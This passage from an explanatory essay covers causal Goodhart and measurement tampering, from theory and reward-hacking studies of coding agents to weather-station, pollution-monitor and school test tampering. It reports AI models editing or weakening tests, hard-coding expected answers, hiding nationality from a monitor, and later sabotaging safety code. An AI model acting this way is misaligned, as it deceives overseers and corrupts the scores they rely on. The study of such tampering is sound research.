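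The effect should be small when the rest of the conversation already reveals the hidden facts, and large when it leaves them ambiguous. Ortega and colleagues derived this mathematically but did not measure it in a language model. High scores on written causal questions wouldn't show whether a language model is subject to the effect, because it could answer them correctly and still misread its own earlier output. As of 2024, researchers also disagreed about whether such scores came from real causal reasoning.

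One way to prevent the delusion is to let the model act during training and have an expert say what they would have done at each point. Training penalizes the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, regardless of the action the model took. The expert must be available throughout training. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered it an open problem to learn the same thing from recordings alone, since a recording can't show what the expert would have done after the model took a different action.

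Standard reinforcement learning theory avoids the error by treating an action as a choice from outside the model, not as a variable with its own causes. DQN's difficulty with the barometer shows that this treatment isn't enough if the learner has no record of its actions.

### What an agent must know to cope with interference

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent copes well with a wide range of interference and ask what it must have learned.

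The two thermometer models fit the same records but give different estimates when someone sets the reading. If the reading is set to 30, the best estimate of the temperature is 20 degrees if temperatures cause readings and 26.4 if readings cause temperatures. If an agent reliably gives the best estimate for set readings, its estimates therefore show which causes the other.

Richens and Everitt prove a general version. They consider changes that replace a variable's value with some function of that value, such as setting it to a constant or shifting it by a fixed amount, and lotteries that pick one of these changes at random. They show that one can reconstruct the whole causal graph, with its probabilities, for every variable that affects the agent's payoff from the agent's best decisions under all these changes and lotteries. The proof varies the odds in the lotteries to find the exact odds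 at which the agent's best decision switches, and these determine the probabilities in the model.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects its payoff. An agent that predicts the temperature meets this condition, but one that operates the heating does not.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If one decision were always best, an agent could make it without knowing anything.
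- The agent does well under changes to every relevant variable, including those it can't see. It may know which change has occurred, which makes its task easier and the theorem stronger.
- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions, for example one where changing a variable affects only the spread of the payoff and never its average.

Even if the agent falls short of the best possible payoff by up to a small amount δ, the error in the reconstructed probabilities is at most roughly proportional to δ, though the graph may be missing weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under these changes.

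They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment, and who must judge their risks without trial and error. If the treatment is a fever reducer, the doctor has to stop treating a normal temperature as a sign of health. A medical AI system that could make such adjustments for every treatment would need to have learned the same causal relationships.

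"Learned" here means only that an observer could work out the causal model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store anything that looks like a graph. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. If the training data fit either causal direction, no learning method can reliably handle a set reading without further assumptions.

The condition about the agent's decision also means that the theorem doesn't cover Ashton's dog, because pressing the button changes what the dog sees before its next choice. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem can be extended to such cases. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can handle many different goals. It also shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of each action can behave optimally without learning how its actions change the world.

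Ashton's dog wanted sunshine, so knowing the causal graph would have been enough to correct it. That knowledge would not be enough to correct an agent whose reward is the barometer reading itself.

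## Experiments in which AI systems alter the measurement they are scored on

In 2017, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* explains that most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem, and that the others could easily avoid it. An image classifier, for example, cannot change the labels that people use to score its answers.

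A coding agent often can reach the tests that mark its work, because it writes files and runs programs in the same folder. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, as an AI example of causal Goodhart. Careful development produces both correct code and good tests, so the two go together. A language model can add passing tests without doing the work that makes the code correct. In a coding task, the graph is

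quality of the code → test result ← changes to the tests

Training can cause this problem even if the tests were a good measure beforehand. Developers trust a score because it matched quality in outputs that did not alter it. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, and it gives the same reward whether the score came from good work or from altering the measurement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the term "amplification" for the way scoring mistakes that are rare under the original model can become common after optimization.

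Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Unlike Ashton's dog, a coding agent whose reward is the test result is not mistaken about its reward when it changes the tests.

### From hand-made to learned tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements at once so that a bad outcome looks good. They did not yet have a model that had learned to do this, and they wrote the tampering by hand. In one dataset, short programs may remove a diamond from a vault, and three measurements check whether it is still there.

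Of the 20,000 programs the researchers treated as untrusted, 40% kept the diamond and gave three positive readings, while 10% gave three positive readings without a diamond. Three positive readings were therefore right 80% of the time, compared with 100% in a simpler, trusted set. In another dataset, of stories about AI systems that must earn a profit, the figure was about 55%. The designers chose these percentages to train detectors, so they are not estimates of how often a trained system would tamper.

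Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, let training find the tampering. In their simplest environment, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in:

box in the hole → camera's view → end of the episode

The agent can break the first arrow by pushing a box in front of the camera, and can then score with both boxes. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so (ignoring any discount on later rewards) the second box raises the total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera.

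In the paper's second environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Part of its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write tests so easy that poor programs passed them. Over ten training runs, the measured reward was high and the results on held-out tests were low. Every test was valid and every result was accurate, but good and bad programs got the same result.

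Farquhar and colleagues' remedy rewards each step without counting the results of later steps. An overseer instead judges in advance whether the step seems useful for later ones. Writing easy tests therefore earns no reward when code later passes them. Models trained this way had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The method doesn't prevent tampering that takes only one step. The researchers had also told the model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training had something to improve, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

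In a third environment, a monitor missed the problem. A model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. The monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and the penalties were close to zero under both kinds of training. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's decisions got much worse, so it had been encoding nationality in the rewritten text in a form the monitor missed. The other model's decisions stayed about as good.

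### Tests that no honest program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted tampering in *ImpossibleBench* without having to judge the code. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails these tests, so no passing program meets the goal, and the pass rate is the tampering rate.

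GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on bugs in real software projects when the researchers had changed one expected answer. When they instead added a check that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of short, single-file problems with one changed answer.

Small changes to the set-up greatly reduced tampering. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and report faulty tests, while o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. On the larger tasks, an option to hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced tampering almost to zero, though the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

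Adding a single sentence to an agent's instructions can also raise the rate of rule-breaking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rules to pass it, but 33% of agents in teams did in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The instructions for teams included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents got that sentence too, 30 of 68 (44%) broke the rules.

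The share of passes that are genuine also depends on how many tasks have faulty tests. Averaged over the models Zhong and colleagues tested, agents allowed repeated attempts passed 83% of the original tasks and 38% of those with contradictory checks. If every pass on an original task is genuine, then 95% of all passes are genuine when a tenth of the tasks have faulty tests, and 69% when half do.

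### What a pass is worth before and after training

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could check exactly whether a model met the goal. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the answer, but the model can change both files. The measurement is whether the check passes, and the goal is a correct answer to the original puzzle.

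The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by a stronger model, o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed. In about 1.2% of these, o4-mini had tampered with the check or the puzzle, so nearly 99% of the passes were real solutions. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate these attempts, then used reinforcement learning to reward passes. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, almost never tampered at the start. By the end, 96.3% of its outputs passed without solving the puzzle, so at most 3.7% of its passes were genuine.

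When the researchers removed the few bad examples and repeated the training, tampering stayed near zero and the same model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating examples, only two learned to tamper. Llama 3.1 8B didn't learn to tamper even with the bad examples.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded solutions to programming-contest problems for passing an incomplete, exploitable set of tests, and audited them with a complete set. The pass rate on the audit tests rose to 0.49 after about 100 training steps and then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the reward tests rose to 0.86. At most about 14% of the solutions that passed the reward tests could therefore also have passed the audit tests. Training on the complete tests suppressed the tampering, but the tampering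 quickly returned when the researchers switched back to rewarding the incomplete tests.

Khalifa and colleagues also tested their models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, before and after training them on the number puzzles. They used another AI model to check the solutions that passed the visible tests for signs of cheating.

| Study and model | Task | Share of passes that were genuine, before | After |
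|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Number puzzles | about 99% (in the examples it imitated) | at most 4% |
| Beigi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Contest problems | most, early in training | at most about 14% |
| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HumanEval | 97% not flagged | 62% not flagged |
| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HumanEval | 96% not flagged | 59% not flagged |

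An unflagged solution may still be wrong for ordinary reasons, so the HumanEval figures overstate how many passes met the goal.

On tasks that require several tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared closely related models that had received different amounts of reinforcement learning. The exploit rate rose from 0.6% to 13.9% with more reinforcement learning, according to a summary in *SpecBench* by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026). *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned classic grid-world safety tests into text and found that optimizing the observed reward widened its gap with a hidden reward that measured safety. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a higher score usually goes with better work early in training, until strong optimization leads to outputs of a kind that the evaluator rarely encountered.

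These environments are closer to real training than they may seem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported reward hacking in production training. One of their findings, as Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, is that reinforcement learning can lead a model to hack its tests using information it already has about how they run. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks later sabotaged safety-related code and cooperated with malicious users in unrelated settings.

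Hu and colleagues, at Meta, repeated the set-up with four open models. One evaluator, which the models could fool in three known ways, determined the reward, while a stricter one only audited the results. When the instructions described the three weaknesses, passes under the first evaluator rose while passes under the second stayed near zero. Forbidding the hacks delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. Honest passes were rare from the start because the tasks were hard, so this result shows that models learn to produce false passes, but not that training made a previously reliable score unreliable.

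Models that nobody had trained to tamper could also learn to do it from examples. After seeing ten passing submissions from one of the trained agents, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its own submissions, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

### Visible tests compared with held-out tests

Outside such environments, nobody can check the goal exactly, so researchers compare an agent's results on tests it sees with its results on held-out tests it never sees. Zhao and colleagues did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. In the database task, the visible tests check each command separately and the held-out tests combine them. The held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both.

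Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the quality of their programs. The largest gap between visible and held-out pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks that need under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that need over 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

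In one case, an agent had to build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It wrote a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it stored the expected answers to the visible tests instead, and scored 97% on them and 0% on the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run only selected among candidates, and it kept the fake because of its higher visible score, which the agent had already forged.

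Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database, written without any attempt to deceive, passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The gap between visible and held-out scores therefore doesn't measure how often models tamper. This may be why weaker models had larger gaps in this study, whereas in *ImpossibleBench* the more capable models generally tampered more.

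*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and had an AI judge label each run. In one set of comparisons, the judge found reward hacking in 51% of GPT-5.4's runs and 71% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Scores also fell further on held-out data in the runs labelled as hacks, but the judge had seen the held-out scores, so the larger drops are not independent evidence that the labels are right.

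Nearly all of these rates come from environments built to make tampering possible, with writable tests, planted shortcuts or tasks that cannot be passed honestly. They measure how often systems tamper when they have the opportunity, but not how often that opportunity arises in ordinary work.

Converting a tampering rate into a correlation between passing and solving also requires knowing how often the agent solves tasks and how often it fails without tampering. Suppose two agents each tamper in 10% of their tasks, passing without solving them, and every real solution passes. The first agent solves 45% of its tasks and fails the other 45%, so the correlation is 0.82. The second solves 89% and fails 1%, and its correlation is only 0.29 because it passes almost everything. Yet 90% of the second agent's passes are real solutions, compared with 82% of the first's.

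### A bound based on the old correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of a correlation that held before optimization. They begin with a reference policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward is an acceptable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under this policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

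By this definition, a landlord who heats the thermometer bulbs is not reward hacking if the rooms stay at 20 degrees on average, because nothing has got worse. It would be reward hacking if the landlord also turned off the heating.

Their main theorem limits how badly optimization can go wrong. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

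The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. To compute it, we divide the frequency of each situation and action under the new policy by its frequency under the reference, average this ratio under the new policy, and subtract 1. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and large if things that were rare under the reference have become common.

The proof splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder, with both rewards in standard units. Under the reference policy, the remainder has variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the remainder's average only by changing how often situations occur, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the increase to √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain above this limit must come from the true reward.

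For the thermometers, r is 0.8. Each combination of room temperature and thermometer error counts as one situation. If someone raises the average reading by one standard deviation, or 5 degrees, by choosing rooms with higher readings while keeping the spread of readings the same, χ² is 1.7. The theorem guarantees that the rooms are at least 1.1 degrees warmer, and the actual increase is 3.2 degrees. If someone instead heats every bulb by 5 degrees, errors that used to be rare become typical and χ² is 15. The theorem then guarantees nothing useful, because it allows the rooms to be up to 6.7 degrees colder. Any policy that raises the average reading by one standard deviation without warming the rooms must have a χ² of at least 1/(1 − r²), or 2.8.

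A limit on χ² also limits how often a policy can tamper. Sorting all situations into tampered and untampered ones shows that if the reference policy tampers in a share ε of them, the new policy's share is at most

ε + √(ε(1 − ε) × χ²)

With χ² = 1, a policy can raise its tampering rate from 1% to about 11%, or from 0.01% to about 1%. Going from 1.2% to 96.3%, the rates in Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, would require a χ² of at least 76. If the reference policy never tampers, any tampering makes the divergence infinite, and the theorem no longer applies.

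The reference policy's own tampering is already included in r and lowers it, as the formula for overwritten readings describes. The theorem also can't guarantee progress. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero.

They turned the theorem into a training method that subtracts a divergence penalty from the proxy reward. The usual penalty for language models compares the probabilities of individual actions, using KL divergence. It can stay small when a slight change in actions leads to very different situations, such as when slightly smaller insulin doses gradually push a patient's blood sugar out of the healthy range. The new penalty measures χ² divergence over situations as well as actions. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

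| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | Usual KL penalty | New χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
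| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy every time, and the new penalty did better every time. However, these results use the best penalty strength, and finding it required knowing the true reward, which a developer would not normally have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the definition differently, by training a policy against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward.

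Only the tomato environment involves tampering with a measurement. A robot can water the plants or stand in a sprinkler, where all of them appear watered:

plants watered → plants appear watered ← robot in the sprinkler

In the traffic environment, the proxy is average speed and the goal is short journeys. The optimized cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway sped up while other drivers waited. The speed measurement stayed accurate but left out most of what mattered to the waiting drivers.

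### Tampering and errors in a learned score

The chatbot environment involves a third problem because its proxy is a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions contain errors. A program that generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score tends to pick an answer that the reward model overrates. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it occurs without any change to how the reward model scores answers.

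*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) discusses a case closer to causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper predicts that this would look much like selection for noise in its data. The experiments were not expected to capture active manipulation of the score, because the models were not powerful enough, and the paper warns that its results might not hold for models capable of it.

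Reward model errors and tampering by the agent need different remedies. A second reward model with independent errors can expose an answer that the first overrates, but it won't help if the agent has changed the records that both models read. Write-protecting the tests stops an agent from editing them, but it doesn't correct a reward model that overrates long answers.

A gap between visible and held-out results can come from either problem. Running a clean copy of the original scorer on the agent's final output helps narrow down the cause. If the score drops, the agent interfered with the scoring. An overrated answer would keep its score. The fake compiler would also keep its 97%, because it left the tests alone and only new test programs could expose it.

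## Field data on tampered thermometers and pollution monitors

Researchers can run a coding agent's program against tests the agent has never seen. They have no equivalent check on the temperature in Paris, so evidence of tampering with a weather station has to come mostly from other instruments.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket is a website where people bet on real-world events, including the day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026 it settled those bets with readings from a single station that Météo-France, the national forecasting service, owns at Charles de Gaulle airport. Mealha (2026) reports in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* that the reading there rose by 4 degrees in twelve minutes on the evening of 6 April. On 15 April the reading reached 18.8 degrees in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9, then jumped to 21.9 in twelve minutes, according to Insurance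 Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that an analytics firm found no other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April. One trader had bet $119 that the day's maximum would not be 18 degrees and made a profit of $21,398. The odds implied about a 0.6% chance of winning.

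Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police about tampering with an automated data system. In a statement to DL News for *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*, it cited "physical findings" on one of its instruments as well as the sensor data. It did not describe the findings, and the April reports name no suspect.

The hair dryer in many headlines, and the lighter that NPR also mentions, were guesses by online forum users. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim note in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the exact cause was still unconfirmed. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the housing for a few minutes would be enough. This makes the guesses plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone used either device.

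Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April but let the earlier results stand. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). The order doesn't establish what happened at the sensor.

If someone did heat the air beside the thermometer, the causal graph is

city temperature → air at the sensor → reading

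with a second arrow from the heat source to the air at the sensor. The thermometer would have measured that air correctly, and as with the fever reducer at the airport, a more accurate instrument would have given the same misleading answer.

The humidity readings fit this graph. Hallali said that humidity fell abruptly at about the same time on 15 April. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees without adding water lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. Altering only the temperature figure would not have lowered the humidity reading, but any source of dry heat would have.

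The bets also depended on the day's maximum temperature, which is unusually easy to change with a brief spike. On 15 April, a short spike raised the maximum by 3.1 degrees. By comparison, an extra 5 degrees for 20 minutes raises a day's average by only 0.07 degrees.

### How the neighbouring stations exposed the spike

A reading of 22 degrees in April is not suspicious by itself. Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* (2026) for the airport station gives an average April maximum of 15.8 degrees and a record of 28.6. The *Fiche climatologique* (2026) for Le Bourget, about 9 km away, gives nearly the same average, 16.1.

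The two stations agree because the same weather causes both readings:

heat source → reading at Charles de Gaulle ← weather → reading at Le Bourget

Subtracting one station's reading from the other's removes most of the effect of the weather and leaves that of the heat source. Suppose April maxima have a standard deviation of 4 degrees, while the difference between the two stations has a standard deviation of 1. A maximum of 22 degrees or more would then occur on about 6% of April days, but the airport would read at least 3 degrees higher than the other station by chance on only about one day in 700.

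The comparison shows that something affected only one station, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with it. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts that flagged both spikes, first suspected sensor drift or a maintenance problem, according to The Independent. The case for tampering also rests on the physical findings and the timing. Both spikes came in the evening, on days when betting was more than double its usual volume.

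The bets still depend on a single sensor after the move to Le Bourget. If Polymarket used the middle reading from five stations instead, someone who wanted a result of 22 degrees on a cool day would have to raise at least three of the readings that far.

Gamblers have interfered with weather records at several other points. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* recounts that speculators reportedly blocked the pipes of rain gauges in 1871. In the 1920s, gamblers offered American weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly temperature, and in St. Louis they changed the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers. The Weather Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures. This could catch a change made on the way, but not a blocked pipe or a bribed official. A second instrument, read by someone else, could expose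 all three kinds of tampering.

### Estimating the damage without seeing the goal

A second measurement can also show how much of a correlation has disappeared, even if nobody ever observes the goal. Let S be an untouched reading of the same temperature, with its own independent error. If the relationships are linear and M and S are related only through the temperature G, then

correlation(M, S) = correlation(M, G) × correlation(S, G)

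Two of the thermometers from the running example each have a correlation of 0.8 with the temperature, so their correlation with each other is 0.64. If someone adds independent shifts with a standard deviation of 5 degrees to the first thermometer, the correlation between the two readings falls to 0.45. An auditor can divide 0.45 by 0.64 and correctly conclude that the first thermometer's correlation with the temperature is down to 71% of its old value. It has fallen from 0.8 to 0.57.

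With a third reading R, also untouched and with its own independent error, the auditor doesn't need any records from before the tampering:

correlation(M, G)² = correlation(M, S) × correlation(M, R) / correlation(S, R)

Here that gives 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.64, or 0.32, whose square root is 0.57.

Comparing two periods also requires that S tracked the goal equally well in both. This may not hold even if the instruments stay the same. If the temperature's standard deviation rose from 4 to 6 degrees, the correlation between two untampered thermometers would rise from 0.64 to 0.80, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that somebody had stopped tampering.

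### China's automatic pollution monitors

The suspected tampering in Paris lasted minutes, whereas local officials in China could adjust pollution figures for years. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examines what happened to the figures when a reform made this much harder.

Before the reform, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. The same local governments had pollution targets to meet, and officials' promotions depended partly on their targets. They could leave out very polluted hours and days, or simply report a lower number. Automation sent the readings to the central government in real time. The instruments and method for measuring PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same. The reform therefore acted mainly on the last arrow in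 this chain:

pollution → air at the monitor → instrument → reported figure

Greenstone and colleagues knew when monitoring was automated in 123 cities with 654 stations. They used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates the level of a series just before and after a known date and attributes a sudden jump to whatever changed on that date. Reported PM10 jumped at automation by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35% of the average after automation and about 41% of the average reported in 2012.

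Satellite data showed no such jump. Aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much sunlight the particles in the atmosphere block, changed by −0.005 against an average of about 0.56, after adjustment for season and weather. Readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities showed no significant jump either.

The size of the jump varied greatly. One station in Zhuzhou had reported an average of around 11 micrograms with little variation before automation, and several times that afterwards. Readings at one Beijing station stayed almost the same. Of 74 cities with good enough data to analyse separately, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and in 12 the estimated increase exceeded 75 micrograms.

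Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held under different treatments of the weather. They found a small jump in the satellite measure in one part of the sample, which they judged too small to matter, and no jump in the full sample.

### Could automation have improved accuracy in other ways?

Automation also brought stricter measurement standards and online checks, so some of the improvement could have come from correcting honest mistakes. For example, a daily average now required at least 20 hours of data instead of 12. But the jump in readings also appeared at stations whose earlier records had few gaps. Mistakes that are as likely to raise a reading as to lower it would weaken the correlation between readings and actual pollution without making the average too low. The size and direction of the jump are therefore better evidence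 of tampering than any improvement in correlation.

Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide provide a further check, because officials had less to gain from changing those figures. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Sulphur dioxide showed no significant jump. Nitrogen dioxide rose by 3 parts per billion, on an average of about 20. That is a smaller proportional increase than for PM10, but it could still reflect something other than the end of tampering.

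Some cities might also have chosen to automate in a clean season to hide their earlier under-reporting. In the 84 cities that automated on the government's deadline, the estimated jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. Both main deadlines fell on 1 January, when pollution in China is usually heavy, but the analysis adjusts for the month, and satellite data showed no corresponding jump.

### Did the figures track pollution more closely?

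Greenstone and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each station's monthly PM10 figure and the satellite measure. The last column of the table uses the product rule from the thermometers to estimate how strongly the reported figures tracked true pollution before automation, as a share of how strongly they did afterwards. This assumes that the satellite measure tracked true pollution equally well in both periods.

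| Adjusted for | Correlation before | Correlation after | Before as a share of after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | 0.138 | 63% |
| Weather | 0.221 | 0.407 | 54% |
| Weather and month | 0.225 | 0.389 | 58% |
| Weather, month and station | 0.120 | 0.121 | 99% |

The agreement improved a great deal in the first three rows, which include differences between stations. The spread of the satellite measurements hardly changed between 2012 and 2014, so greater variation in pollution probably explains little of this improvement.

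The last row shows whether a station's figures rose above their usual level in months when satellites detected more haze. This relationship was no more reliable after automation than before. Greenstone and colleagues call this an important caveat, and note that the satellite measure varies little over time at any one place. Earlier research had also found that satellites and ground monitors agree less well in comparisons of this kind.

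Another possible explanation is that officials scaled down every reading. If officials at one station multiplied every reading by 0.7, the figures would be far too low, but their correlation with pollution at that station would not change. If officials elsewhere used a different multiplier, comparisons between the stations would become less reliable. After automation, the average reading rose by 41% and the spread of daily readings within a month rose by about 42%, as would be expected if every reading had previously been multiplied by about 0.7. Leaving out the dirtiest days would normally have reduced the spread by a larger proportion than the average. The study didn't test the scaling explanation, and different methods in different cities could have produced the same overall figures.

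Officials also seem to have adjusted more where the air was worse. Cities with higher estimated pollution before automation were more likely to show a significant jump, and so were poorer cities. This under-reporting makes dirty cities look more like clean ones, much as an agent who adds part of the gap between a target and the true temperature makes cold rooms look more like warm ones. However, the estimates of earlier pollution came from a model trained on the readings after automation. Those readings also determine the size of the jump, so part of the association may be an artefact of the method.

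### Interference that reaches the air before the instrument does

Sending an instrument's readings straight to the central government stops officials from editing them on the way, but people can still clean the air around the instrument. Greenstone and colleagues mention press reports of people spraying water in front of a monitor, although regulators told the researchers that selective and false reporting were the typical methods of manipulation. A water spray, like a heat source in Paris, leaves the instrument correctly measuring air that no longer represents the city's.

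The new Chinese system checks for tampering by comparing nearby monitors and raising an alert when their readings disagree. It would miss a city that sprayed water at all of its monitors, because the spraying would affect neighbouring readings in a similar way. Satellite readings would be much harder to distort because they measure the whole column of air above the city.

People who operate monitors may also have reasons to cooperate with those they measure. *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, a discussant's slides on a newer study of pollution control in China, describes evidence that new collusive ties formed through procurement as a result of a reform, and that under-reporting followed.

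## Field data on altered test scores

Economists have studied test tampering at schools in Chicago, New York and India using supervised retests and the traces that tampering leaves in the scores. They use retests because a test of what pupils know can only be checked with another test, whereas a pollution monitor can be checked by satellite.

A school can raise its scores by teaching the subject, by coaching pupils for the format of the test, or by changing their answers:

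teaching → knowledge → score ← coaching or changed answers

Teaching acts through the goal variable, as turning up the radiators did for the thermometers.

Coaching covers test-taking skills such as pacing and guessing instead of leaving a blank. It is a parametric intervention, like the heat sources taped to the bulbs. If every pupil gains the same amount, neither teaching nor coaching changes the correlation between score and knowledge, but coaching that helps some pupils more than others lowers the correlation.

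Changing an answer is a structural intervention on that answer, which then no longer depends on the pupil. Suppose a 40-question test has a correlation of 0.80 with knowledge, every question is equally informative, and a teacher corrects the same six answers for a whole class. The other 34 answers still reflect what each pupil knows, so the correlation within the class only falls to about 0.78, by the standard Spearman–Brown formula for shortening a test. The greater unfairness is to equally knowledgeable pupils in the next classroom, whose teacher left their answers alone.

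### Changed answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, searched Chicago public school records for classrooms with altered test scores. They had pupils' answers to every question on one reading test and three maths tests a year, for grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000.

They looked for two signs of tampering. If a teacher changes answers, the class's scores should jump and then rise little or even fall the next year, because the pupils learned nothing from the change. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against those of other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

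(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile this year and the 10th the next gets 1.71, while a class at the 50th percentile both years gets 0.5.

The other sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for blocks of identical answers unlikely to arise by chance, for answers that agreed too closely across a class, for agreement concentrated on a few questions, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

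Suspicious answers and large swings in scores can each have an innocent cause, so the estimate depends on how often they occur together. The two were almost unrelated in most classrooms, but the share with large swings rose steeply among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from ordinary classrooms and counted the excess above it as cheating. Depending on the cut-offs, they estimated that cheating occurred on at least one of the four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year.

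The true figure is probably higher. In tests on deliberately altered records, the method detected the changes only 4% of the time when three answers were corrected for a quarter of a class, and less than 60% of the time when six were corrected for half the class. The method also does not count a practice that seemed common, in which teachers fill in questions that pupils left blank, often with the same letter throughout.

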